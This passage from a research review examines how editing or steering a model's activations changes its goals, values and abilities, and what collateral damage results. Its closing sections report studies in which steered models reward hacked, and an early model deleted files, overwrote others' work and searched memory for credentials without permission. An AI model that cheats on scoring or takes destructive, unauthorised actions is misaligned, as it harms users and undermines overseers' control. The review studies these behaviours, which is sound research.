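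The first approach looked for the current goal in the activations. Linear probes predicted quite accurately which achievement the agent would complete next, and which item it would gather or craft. But probes trained only on the game's raw state did just as well, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the next step obvious. If an agent has no wood and is standing next to a tree, a probe can predict from those facts alone that it will gather wood. Steering with the probes' directions also failed to make the agent pursue other goals.

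Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent with 12 new rewards, such as for killing cows, mining coal or placing stone on lava, while penalising large changes to the weights. The researcher then transferred the weights that had changed most to the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for it to match the fully retrained copy on the new reward.

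Training on the same reward with five different sets of game worlds changed many of the same weights each time. Almost none would overlap by chance, so these weights seem to be related to the reward. Training on different goals also changed some of the same weights. The overlap was particularly large between hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, which makes sense because both require exploring, surviving and fighting.

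When the researcher grafted the weights for two goals at once and averaged any that they shared, the agent mostly pursued both, so one graft usually preserved most of what the other had gained. But these tests measured only how well the agent did on the new rewards. If the graft for making torches had also made the agent worse at killing cows, its score for torches would not have shown it.

In the write-up's interpretation, the grafts strengthened reflexes the agent already had. Grafting the coal weights, for example, may make the agent respond more strongly to coal. Such an agent would be much closer to a collection of drives than to a planner with a target, which suggests that its goals are distributed over many weights, some of which serve several goals. There was no common set of goal weights that an editor could redirect to a new goal. Grafting also requires first training the agent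 on the new reward, which goal editing is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Goals that come from a prompt

A language model can take on a goal described in its prompt. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B text maps of small grids and asked it to move to a goal square. They tried to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. On 11 × 11 grids, linear probes identified 39.1% of the cells correctly, while probes with an extra nonlinear layer identified 75.7%. Linear probes like those in the Craftax experiment can therefore miss information that a network holds. An editor may also be unable to change such information by adding a fixed direction to the activations.

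Even where the researchers could read the goal's location, they could not easily change it. They made pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed only in the position of the goal or the agent and had different best moves. They ran the model on one grid with some of its activations replaced by those from the other. Replacing activations in a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at every token of the map. Replacing them in all layers at once did change it. In other pairs, where both grids had the same best move, the replacements left the model's move unchanged in all 144 cases.

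Arghal and colleagues conclude that the information is distributed across layers. But redundant copies in several layers could produce the same result, because the unedited layers would still hold the original location. To distinguish the two, an experimenter could replace the activations in every layer except one and check whether that layer alone preserves the original move. The edit that worked is not very useful for retargeting, since replacing the map's activations in every layer is much like giving the model a different map.

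Gupta, Krier and Matlin (2026) made a more selective edit in *When Goals Leak Across Relationships*. They had the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct advise two clients with opposite goals, such as keeping money available and investing it for long-term growth. The model kept its intermediate results for both clients' messages in a shared cache so that it didn't have to process earlier text again. In 166 of 640 test decisions, it did not choose the option that matched the current client's goal.

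The researchers then erased part of the cache at the words that stated the other client's goal. They set only the "values", the content that later words can draw on, to zero in layers 12 to 20. This corrected 23 of the 166 decisions and spoiled none of the 474 that had been right. Erasing the same number of the other client's words that stated no goal had a smaller effect. Erasing part of the current client's own goal pushed the model away from that goal in all 20 scenarios.

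This edit was unusually clean, partly because the cache keeps each client's words in separate places, so the editors could erase one goal without having to find its direction among many others. They knew where to look because they had written the prompts, whereas a goal learned in training has no known location of this kind. The edit was also weak, since 143 of the 166 decisions stayed wrong. The goal was spread over many of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. Erasing it only in the three most informative of the 32 heads per layer, over a slightly wider range of layers, shifted the model's preferences about a fifth as much as erasing it in all 32.

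### No study links overlap to damage

No published study appears to have measured how much an agent's goal features overlap with its other features and then checked whether an edit does the most harm where the overlap is greatest. So none of the experiments described here shows that a goal is stored in superposition, or that superposition made an edit harmful.

The Craftax experiment comes closest because it measures both how many weights pairs of goals share and how well the goals survive a joint graft. But it does not test whether goals that share more weights interfere more. Sharing weights is also different from having overlapping directions. Zombie hunting and skeleton hunting probably share weights because they require the same skills. This structural coupling could occur even in a network with plenty of room for every feature.

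A direct test of whether interference or structural coupling causes the damage would need directions for the goal and for several unrelated skills. If interference is the cause, strengthening the edit should first harm the skills whose directions overlap most with the goal's. Under structural coupling, the harm should instead depend on what the network computes from the goal, regardless of overlap.

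### Would the agent's skills suit a new goal?

In the discussion of *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah questioned Wentworth's assumption that an agent's search will work for any target. An agent can consider only a tiny fraction of all possible plans, so much of its skill lies in which plans it comes up with, and training may have tuned that skill to one goal.

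Shah's example was A*, a standard method for finding the shortest path. It first explores the options with the lowest total of distance so far and estimated distance remaining. The estimate is called a heuristic, and the search is only fast if it is good. A miner using A* to find coal needs a heuristic for how far away the coal is. If an editor changes the target to iron but leaves the heuristic alone, the miner will keep exploring places that look close to coal. Shah argued that the editor would also have to change the heuristic, and that it is unclear how.

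Wentworth replied that a general search process can produce its own heuristics by relaxing the problem, which means ignoring some of its constraints. For example, if we ignore the walls of a maze, we can use the straight-line distance as a quick estimate for any destination. He expected such heuristics to depend mostly on the environment and very little on the goal.

Shah asked why training would favour general heuristics in an agent that only ever has one goal, when specialised ones would be more efficient. Wentworth had in mind an agent that sets itself many subgoals and uses the same search for each, so the search would have to work for many targets even if the final goal never changed. Shah accepted that training could produce such an agent and saw no strong reason why retargeting it would fail. He still expected real systems to be closely tuned to the domains they were trained on, with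 search playing a smaller part.

They also disagreed about people. Shah doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult's search, even if they could read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, because people already take on arbitrary tasks. He mentioned someone whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. But he conceded that most people rarely use this ability and mostly "operate out of cache".

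Another commenter pointed to the chess program Stockfish. If someone retargeted it to have as many pawns as possible, its methods for judging which side is winning would no longer speed up the search, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless.

The small agents mostly support Shah. Mini and colleagues found it harder to redirect the maze network to squares far from the route to its old corner, and the Craftax agent had separate weights for separate goals. The language model in the grid world is better evidence for Wentworth, since it pursued goals it was given only in a prompt. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. But when the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned in training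 to associate keys with progress in games.

If Shah is right, an agent may pursue its new goal clumsily even after a perfect edit. A miner whose goal has been changed from coal to iron may still have heuristics only for coal. It has not lost any skill, so its clumsiness is not collateral damage, but it could be as slow to find iron as a miner whose skills the edit had harmed. To tell the two apart, testers would need to check skills useful for either goal, such as digging and avoiding lava.

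## What does steering cost in abilities and unrelated behaviour?

Researchers have tested many steered language models for changes in abilities and unrelated behaviour. They mostly steered topics, tones and habits rather than goals, but an engineer could steer a goal with the same techniques. Weak steering usually leaves scores on knowledge and reasoning tests almost unchanged, though it can cause unintended shifts in the model's opinions and habits. Stronger steering often also makes the model worse at other tasks.

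### Building a steering direction

Suppose a researcher wants to control how much a model flatters its users. The usual method, contrastive activation addition, starts with pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair contain the same question, but one continues with a flattering answer and the other with an honest one. The researcher runs the model on both and records the activation vector at a chosen layer, h⁺ for the flattering answer and h⁻ for the honest one. The steering direction is the average difference over all N pairs, as Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, writes it:

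v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻).

The direction equals the average of the flattering activations minus the average of the honest ones. The subtraction cancels whatever the two answers have in common, such as the topic. Averaging over many pairs (Raj used 900 for flattery) shrinks differences that vary at random from pair to pair. But anything that regularly accompanies flattery, such as warmth, remains mixed into the direction.

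The researcher then steers the model by adding v, multiplied by a strength α, to its activations. A negative α makes the model less flattering. The same α can steer weakly in one layer and strongly in another, because the typical length of an activation vector differs between layers and models. Raj therefore also reports the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of an activation vector in that layer. A value of 0.2 means that the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical activation vector.

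Researchers choose α by trial and error on set-aside examples. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tried values from 0.5 to 4 and looked for the best balance between changing one property and preserving a related one. Raj tried nine values from −2 to 2 and accepted only those that kept losses on three ability tests within a fixed limit. These choices strongly affect how much damage a study finds, so two studies of the same method can reach quite different conclusions.

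### A safe range of strengths

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure side effects systematically. The company steered its model Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 SAE features related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20, and tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. For all 29 features, accuracy was highest at strengths between −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range, in some cases until the model was unusable. Questions about biomedical research gave similar results.

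The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues give reason to expect this pattern, because they filter out interference only until it grows about as large as a real signal. But the pattern could have another cause. Anthropic suggested that adding a constant may put the model into internal states that are "extreme or 'ungrammatical'". Later layers might handle such states badly even if no features overlapped.

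Inside the safe range, steering also had side effects that MMLU would not have revealed. Raising the strength of a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender-bias score by 10%, but also its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration changed it by only 3.9%.

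These two political opinions often appear together in what people write, so structural coupling may explain the link better than overlap does. In preliminary tests, Anthropic also found that prompts asking for a political stance had comparable off-target effects. This suggests that the model associates the two opinions, and that shifting one by any method will tend to shift the other. Some side effects were beneficial. A feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced bias scores in all nine categories that Anthropic tested, without lowering accuracy on the bias questions.

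### Lower scores on knowledge tests

Later work found much larger losses. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that takes a request such as "be funny", finds SAE features that distinguish funny text from other text, and chooses a strength for each. They steered two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, towards 14 styles while the models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. For comparison, they also put each request in the prompt, with and without Auto Steer. Another language model scored each answer for coherence and for how well it matched the requested style.

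| Model and method | Requested style (out of 5) | Coherence (out of 5) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no request | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64% |
| 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 53% |
| 70B, no request | 3.09 | 4.9 | 86% |
| 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 87% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79% |

The losses varied greatly with the style. Steering the smaller model to be concise or diplomatic, styles that MMLU questions tend to elicit anyway, left its accuracy at about 61%. Steering it to be humorous reduced its accuracy to 32%, and steering it to be educational reduced it to 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. Some of these errors may reflect a lost ability to follow the required answer format rather than lost knowledge, because the researchers counted incorrectly formatted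 answers as wrong.

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that the steering mechanism, rather than the requested styles, causes most of the damage, since prompting for the same styles caused none. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the prompts changed the style much less, and barely at all in the larger model. The condition that combined prompting with Auto Steer is more convincing. In the smaller model, it produced the requested style more strongly than Auto Steer alone and lost less accuracy, so a larger change in style does not have to mean a larger loss of accuracy. However, the researchers tested only the steering strengths that Auto Steer chose, and weaker settings might have done far less harm.

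### Steering compared with prompting

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) varied the steering strength. Their benchmark, SteerScope, covers 19 steering methods, two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning. They used each to make Google's small open Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, bring up chosen concepts in their answers. They tested 500 concepts, each with 72 pairs of example responses for building the edit.

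SteerScope has 15 metrics. One measures how clearly an answer expresses the concept, on a scale from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects on fluency, relevance to the question, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, social bias, truthfulness and refusals. The other three measure how well an edit works in other languages and how much it depends on the example data. Yang and colleagues calculated a combined side-effect score by dividing the change in each of the 11 metrics by that metric's full range and averaging the results. A combined score of 0.10 means that the metrics worsened by an average of 10% of their full range.

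No steering method beat a prompt tailored to each concept on both concept expression and combined side effects. A-PSR, one of the strongest methods, learns a direction and adjusts its strength for every token. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with combined side-effect scores of 0.11 and 0.12. The researchers also recalculated the side-effect score with a million random sets of weights for its 11 metrics. In more than 99.8% of them, no method beat the tailored prompt on both measures. When the weights mostly favoured a few metrics, this held in 89% of cases for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

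For methods with an adjustable strength, increasing the strength generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. An editor can therefore adjust the strength to choose a trade-off between them, but not to avoid the trade-off. At low strengths, some methods slightly improved the smaller model's MMLU scores. Reversing the steering direction removed the improvement or turned it into a loss, so the improvement depended on the particular direction and wasn't just the result of a small disturbance.

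Some drops in these scores are a direct result of the requested edit rather than collateral damage. For example, a recipe becomes less relevant when the model brings up volcanoes as the editor asked. The results for prompting show how much relevance must be lost to bring up the concept. The table gives the average change in three scores, each on a scale from 0 to 2, for the larger model on 50 of the concepts. For the three steering methods, the researchers used the strength that gave the best overall balance of these scores.

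| Method | Concept expression | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | +1.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Fixed prompt | +1.45 | −0.51 | +0.03 |
| A-PSR | +1.41 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Difference of averages | +0.46 | −0.38 | −0.14 |
| SAE feature | +0.20 | −0.30 | −0.23 |

Given a fixed prompt to include the concept even if it made no sense, the model did so in fluent but often irrelevant answers. A-PSR had almost the same effect and kept the answers more relevant, so steering can sometimes do better than a crude instruction. The plain difference of averages did much worse. It reduced relevance about ten times as much as the tailored prompt did and had less than half the effect, so much of that reduction must be collateral damage.

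The side effects also tended to be worse in languages other than English. When the questions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, most methods still expressed the concepts about as strongly as in English. In the smaller model, however, 11 of 13 methods reduced relevance more than they had in English, and nine reduced fluency more. With the difference-of-averages method, both losses were more than twice as large as in English.

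### Side effects that ability tests miss

Goyal and Daumé divide specificity, the absence of side effects, into three parts. An edit has general specificity if it preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, control specificity if it preserves properties closely related to the target, and robust specificity if it still preserves those related properties in unusual or misleading situations. After engineers retarget the miner from coal to iron, they could check whether it still walks and fights well, whether it still uses coal as fuel, and whether it still does so in a mine designed to confuse it.

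Goyal and Daumé steered four open models to answer from a supplied passage rather than from memory when the two disagreed. For example, when asked who won the 1994 American college basketball championship, a steered model should name the team in the passage, even if it would name another from memory. Five methods raised accuracy on this task by 8 to 27 percentage points. Most edits barely affected MMLU scores, though one method lowered a Llama model's score by 27 points. Without a passage, the models still answered from memory about as well as before.

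The edits failed the robustness test in every case. This test gives the model an irrelevant passage, such as one about the 1996 championship, and the model should answer from memory instead. Steering lowered accuracy on these questions by 10 to 25 points. Qwen-7B's accuracy fell from an already low 25% to between 1% and 8%. The examples used to build the directions included no irrelevant passages, so they did not distinguish using a relevant passage from using any passage. This gap alone could have caused the damage, even if no features overlapped. Goyal and Daumé also found that steering a model to be more willing to answer harmless requests can weaken its refusals of harmful ones.

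In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects across a wider range of behaviour. They used five methods to steer refusals, hallucinations and social bias in three open models, and measured the effects with 18 datasets. Before testing, they rejected any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. With the remaining settings, reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average. Scores for social behaviours (such as flattering users or claiming human traits) and for moral and political judgements changed by about 5% in two of the models and by more than 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. In the worst case, a measure of social behaviour worsened by 76%.

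These averages count changes in either direction, so they measure disturbance more than harm. Some of the changes were hard to predict. Steering the models to hallucinate less shifted Llama's political answers by as much as 25% to the right and Gemma's by as much as 28% to the left. Steering against one kind of social bias sometimes made another kind worse. When Siu and colleagues dropped the check on ordinary instructions, the side effects often more than doubled. This check may be why reasoning held up so much better than under Auto Steer. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports similar side effects for between 33% and 50% of the behaviour pairs tested.

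Even for abilities, tests can detect only the losses they measure. Raj steered seven behaviours in four open models, including willingness to accept correction and desire for survival, which are closer to goals than a topic or a tone is. For each behaviour and direction, Raj chose the strength that changed the behaviour most without appearing to lower the score on any of three tests of knowledge and reasoning by more than a fixed number of points, then repeated the measurement on new questions. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. With a limit of one point, Raj found no usable strength in 32 of 56 cases, and only nine of the remaining 24 met both conditions on the new questions, though random error in the tests may explain some of these failures.

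The settings chosen under the three-point limit still damaged abilities that the limit didn't cover. Accuracy on school-level mathematics problems fell by about ten points on average, although Raj used only 64 problems and the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. The models also got worse at predicting ordinary text, and this loss tended to grow with the relative strength of the steering (rank correlation 0.82).

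### What the benchmarks leave open

All these studies compare a model's scores before and after steering. A lower score could be due to overlap between features, structural coupling, a direction that contains more than the editor intended, or activations far outside their normal range. All four would do more harm as steering strength increased, so the trade-off between effect and damage cannot be used to distinguish between them. Siu and colleagues present superposition only as a candidate explanation for their results. They write that confirming it would require isolating the overlapping features behind a particular side effect and showing that the steering direction acts on them. Raj compared the overlap between pairs of steering directions with how much steering one behaviour affected the other, and found only a weak relationship (rank correlation 0.29).

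Most of the models had fewer than ten billion parameters, and the largest, apart from Claude 3 Sonnet, which dates from 2024, had 70 billion. Steering may do less damage to larger models. The larger Llama lost 14 points on MMLU, compared with 20 for the smaller one, but A-PSR damaged the larger Gemma about as much as the smaller one. These results give little basis for predicting how steering would affect today's most capable models.

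The tests also consist mostly of single questions, whereas a goal guides an agent through many steps. An edit to a goal would have to stay active throughout, so small losses could add up. If an agent completes each step correctly 99% of the time and can't recover from errors, it will finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time. If an edit lowers its success rate on each step to 98%, it will finish about 13% of the time. A loss of one percentage point would count as excellent preservation on any of these benchmarks, but it would reduce the number of tasks this agent finishes by almost two thirds.

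## What else changes when a value or a motive is steered?

A few recent studies steer values and motives, which are closer to goals than most of what the steering benchmarks cover. Steering one value often shifts others. The overlap between steering directions explains these shifts less well than one might expect. Some of the shifts may be reasonable, because people who hold one value tend to hold certain others.

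### Four overlapping values

In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) steered which values a model emphasises when it answers questions about climate change. The four values were factual accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations and nature. They found a direction for each by contrastive activation addition, comparing the model's activations on 1,255 questions when it was prompted to play someone who holds that value with its activations under a neutral prompt.

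The four directions overlap heavily. Pan and colleagues put the overlaps at 0.70 to 0.85, but in the model they studied most, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, they range from 0.54 to 0.87:

| | Accuracy | Technology | Justice | Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Technology | 0.62 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Justice | 0.54 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Future | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 1 |

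Adding the justice direction at strength 1 therefore also moves the activations by 0.87 along the future direction, 0.77 along the technology direction and 0.54 along the accuracy direction. Changing the strength scales these unintended shifts by the same factor.

Pan and colleagues trace these large overlaps to a component that all four directions share. Playing any of the four characters makes the model more opinionated than the neutral prompt does, whatever the opinion, and the averaging keeps this difference. The shared component accounts for 77% of the variation among the four directions. A lack of room can't explain the overlaps, since four directions would fit at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. Much of the overlap may therefore come from how the researchers built the directions, not from how tightly the model packs its features.

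### Cancelling the overlap

If an editor knows the overlaps, some algebra can cancel them. Take two values whose directions overlap by 0.7, and suppose the editor adds the first at strength a and the second at strength b. The activations then move by a + 0.7b along the first direction and by 0.7a + b along the second. To get a movement of 1 along the first and 0 along the second, the editor has to solve

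a + 0.7b = 1 and 0.7a + b = 0.

The second equation gives b = −0.7a. Substituting this into the first gives 0.51a = 1, so a is about 1.96 and b about −1.37. The editor adds nearly twice as much of the requested value as before and subtracts a large amount of the other. With more values, the editor can find all the strengths by multiplying the list of requested movements by the inverse of the overlap matrix.

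The separation is exact, but it requires a larger edit. The combined vector in this example is 1.4 times as long as the original, so the squared shifts it causes in unrelated features are typically about twice as large. For social justice in the 3B model, the overlaps in the table imply a vector about 2.2 times as long. If the editor keeps the length fixed instead, the activations move less than half as far along the justice direction.

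To test the correction, Pan and colleagues had another language model judge whether each steered answer or an unsteered one emphasized a given value more. A tie counted as half a win, so a win rate of 50% means no change. The net steering effect is the steered answers' win rate on the requested value minus their average win rate on the other three. The table shows the results for three models, with net effects calculated from unrounded figures.

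| Model | Directions | Requested value | Other values | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | Character, uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3B | Character, corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3B | Probe, uncorrected | 55.5% | 49.7% | 5.8% |
| Llama 8B | Character, uncorrected | 50.2% | 48.9% | 1.2% |
| Llama 8B | Character, corrected | 52.9% | 48.9% | 4.0% |
| Llama 8B | Probe, uncorrected | 49.8% | 49.7% | 0.1% |
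| Qwen 7B | Character, uncorrected | 59.6% | 57.1% | 2.5% |
| Qwen 7B | Character, corrected | 65.0% | 57.8% | 7.2% |

The correction raised the net effect in the 3B model from 5.9% to 14.0%, and some individual answers changed a lot. When asked how pollution in Los Angeles compares with the 1970s, the model steered towards justice gave a purely technical comparison without the correction. With the correction, it still reported that unhealthy days had fallen by 45%, but it framed the answer around low-income and minority residents. Overall, though, the improvement was modest. Telling the model to emphasise the requested value gave a net effect of 16.9%, not significantly different from the 14.0% with corrected steering.

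### Why exact separation achieved so little

In the 3B model, there was hardly any spillover to remove. Before the correction, the steered answers won 49.4% of comparisons on the other three values, even though the edit had moved the activations more than half as far along those directions as along the requested one. After the correction, they won only 42.9%, so the other values received less emphasis than they would have without steering. This drop counts as an improvement in the net effect, but 49.4% is the better result if the aim is to leave the other values alone. Some of the drop may be a proper consequence of the edit, because an answer of limited length that says more about justice has less room for economics.

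In the other two models, the correction didn't reduce spillover. The net effect rose because the steered answers emphasized the requested value more. Human annotators found a similar pattern in 240 comparisons from the 3B model. On the requested value, they preferred the steered answer 15% of the time before the correction and 33% after it. On the other values, they preferred it 12% of the time before and 14% after.

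The separation is also exact only at the layer where the editor adds the vector, and only along the four directions. Later layers may use different directions for the same values. In the 8B model, Pan and colleagues trained linear probes to detect which values a question involves. The probes' directions were almost perpendicular to the character directions for the same values, with cosines between 0.01 and 0.09. An edit that cancels all movement along a value's character direction could therefore still change how the model uses that value. The effect of an edit also varied between questions, with a standard deviation nearly twelve times the average effect, and a single fixed correction can't adapt to that.

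The probe directions test more directly how much overlap matters, because they overlap with each other by at most 0.21. Pan and colleagues call them "causally inert" and put their net steering effect at about 0%. That fits the 8B model, where the effect was 0.1%, although the uncorrected character directions barely worked there either. It doesn't fit the 3B model, where the probe directions had a net effect of 5.8%, compared with 5.9% for the uncorrected character directions, and raised the requested value slightly more. So two sets of directions with very different overlaps had almost the same effect and the same spillover. But the measurements are noisy. On a subset of 50 questions, the probe directions had a smaller net effect than the character directions when scored by one judge model, and a larger one when scored by another.

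Comparisons between sets of values don't show a clear link with overlap either. Pan and colleagues measure how entangled a set of directions is by its condition number, which is 1 when all of them are perpendicular. It was 24.4 for the four climate values and 5.3 for four values from medical ethics. Uncorrected steering should therefore have been more precise in medical ethics, but the net effect there was only 2.5%, and the correction added 11.7 points, compared with 8.1 for climate. When Pan and colleagues split the climate values more finely, the condition number rose to 158 for eight values, 209 for ten and 330 for twelve. The uncorrected net effect was negative for eight and ten values, but for twelve it was 6.0%, about the same as for four.

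The correction improved the character directions in every model and both subject areas, so their overlap probably does some harm. But removing the overlap leaves most of the problem of controlling a value unsolved. The judges also scored only what an answer emphasised. A model can emphasise social justice in an answer without pursuing it when it acts, so these results apply only partly to goals.

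### Values that go together in people

Pan and colleagues distinguish mechanical leakage, which they consider always undesirable, from genuine relations between values, which a user may want to preserve. A user who wants two values to rise together can request both, but the correction handles such requests badly when the two directions are close. When the researchers requested justice and duties to the future together, the net effect was 15.5% without the correction and 3.5% with it. These two directions overlap by 0.87, the most of any pair, and the values are closely related in debates about climate. The overlap matrix alone therefore can't show how much of the spread is leakage and how much reflects a real relation.

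Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, compared three small open models with human data, using a map from the World Values Survey that places societies on two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, such as security and caution towards strangers, to self-expression. They placed the models on this map by giving them dilemmas with two possible answers, such as whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones, and measuring the probability of each answer.

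They then steered the models along one axis and divided the movement along the other axis by the intended movement. A perfectly specific edit would score 0, and an edit that moved the model equally far along both axes would score 1. Across all 300 test dilemmas, the ratio was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. In dilemmas about the law, it was 0.52, 0.77 and 0.79 respectively. Also describing a particular country's values in the prompt reduced Llama's ratio to 0.53 overall and 0.36 for the law, but made much less difference to the other two models.

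The two axes are also correlated across real countries (r = 0.474), so Dang and colleagues argue that the coupling is "not necessarily an artifact". They found the same coupling with prompts as well as with steering. As with the linked political opinions in Claude 3 Sonnet, this suggests structural coupling more than interference.

The correlation may still be too weak to explain all of the movement. If both axes had the same spread, a correlation of 0.474 would mean that a country one unit further along one axis is on average about 0.47 units further along the other. Most of the models' ratios are well above 0.47. The comparison is rough because the ratio ignores the direction of the unintended movement and differences between countries don't show what would happen if one country changed.

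*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) makes a more detailed comparison, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which arranges values in a circle. Neighbours such as achievement and power support each other, and opposites such as self-direction and conformity conflict. With 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart, the circle predicts how similar each pair of steering directions should be. Neighbours should have a cosine of about 0.95, values a quarter of the way round should have a cosine of 0, and opposites should have a cosine of −1.

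For directions computed from differences between activations, the measured similarities followed these predictions moderately well. In a base version of Qwen with 9 billion parameters, the rank correlation was 0.46 for contrastive activation addition and 0.51 for a method that uses an SAE. In the version trained to follow instructions, these fell to 0.24 and 0.33. The steered models' behaviour showed the same structure. Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each value in turn and measured the effect on the other 19. Steering with these directions tended to strengthen values near the target on the circle and weaken those opposite it.

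Other methods search directly for a vector that produces the desired answers. These vectors strengthened the target value about as well, but their directions showed almost no correlation with the circle, and their effects on other values were less predictable. Different vectors can therefore strengthen the same value with different side effects, so a side effect of one vector may be avoidable with another.

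This test would not detect an edit that strengthened every value equally, because Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of all 20 directions before comparing them and removed similar averages from the behavioural results. Pan and colleagues found this kind of shared component in their four directions.

### When is the spread damage?

Suppose an engineer steers an agent towards achievement and it also comes to value power more. According to Schwartz's theory, people who value achievement tend to value power too, so the model may represent human values accurately. But the engineer may have wanted an ambitious research assistant that doesn't seek control over others, and wanting to achieve things doesn't require wanting power.

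Whether a side effect counts as collateral damage depends partly on what the engineer intended. The natural comparison is again an imaginary agent that had the new value from the start. If the engineer meant to imitate a typical person with that value, the imaginary agent would share the related values too, so changes to them would be a proper consequence of the edit. The same changes would be collateral damage if the engineer meant to change one value and keep the rest. A correlation between values in people therefore can't settle whether a side effect is damage.

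Prompts can help show what a model associates with a value. Pan and colleagues had the 8B Llama model answer 20 questions in the role of each of their four characters, and scored the answers for each value from 0 to 10. On average, the character's own value rose by 2.2 points and the others fell by 0.3. The justice character also raised duties to the future by 0.9, which fits how closely the two values are related, but lowered technology and economics by 0.4. Yet the steering directions for justice and technology, built from these characters, overlap by 0.70. The model can apparently play an advocate of justice without scoring higher on technology, so if steering towards justice did raise that score, it would be hard to argue that the rise correctly reflects how values go together.

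### Desperation, calm and reckless actions

A motive can affect what an agent does as well as what it says. Anthropic researchers extracted directions for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories the model had written about characters who felt each one, and then steered the model with them. As *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) discusses, steering towards desperation made the model more likely to reward hack, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task, but its text showed no sign of desperation. Steering away from calm also increased reward hacking, but this time the model wrote in agitated capitals and stated that it intended to cheat.

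These vectors are not quite motives, because the same one is active whether the model is processing its own situation, a user's or a fictional character's. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, a 2026 critique, argues that they also don't function like emotions in animals, because they change Claude's output without the shifts in attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions produce. They do affect which actions the model takes, an effect that few other steering experiments measure.

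Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that steering the model towards peaceful or relaxed states made destructive actions more common. The researchers collected real coding sessions in which an early version of the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work. They cut each session off just before the destructive step and had the model continue from there while they steered it. Destructive actions became less common when they steered it towards frustration or paranoia, or towards traits such as caution and perfectionism.

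The pattern seems to depend on how much the model deliberates. Steering toward positive emotions made the model less likely to stop and reason before acting, and steering toward negative emotions or careful traits made it more likely to. In sessions without steering, positive emotion vectors were also more active before destructive actions than before the model paused to think. If deliberation is the link, the coupling is structural, and a correction like the one Pan and colleagues used would not prevent it.

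Together, the two sets of results suggest that making an agent calmer to stop it from cheating might also make it more likely to delete someone's files. This is only a possibility, since the findings come from different models and nobody has reported both effects for the same edit.

Even the direction of an effect can be hard to predict. In one session, the early Mythos version searched a computer's memory for login credentials it was not supposed to have. Strengthening an SAE feature for unsafe and risky code made this search much rarer, because the model more often recognised the task as unsafe and refused. Weakening the feature also made the search rarer, because the model never considered searching memory and used ordinary methods instead. In other settings, a moderate increase made misconduct more common and a larger one made it less common.

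Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden act and its wrongness. The ten emotion vectors closest to the unsafe-code feature all represent intense negative emotions. The top three (hateful, disgusted and enraged) have an overlap of 0.13 with it, which is small but far more than two random directions would have in a space of thousands of dimensions. The overlap could mean that the model links risky code with disapproval, or that steering the feature disturbs the emotion vectors through interference, but measuring it doesn't show which.

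### Do the vectors represent motives or situations?

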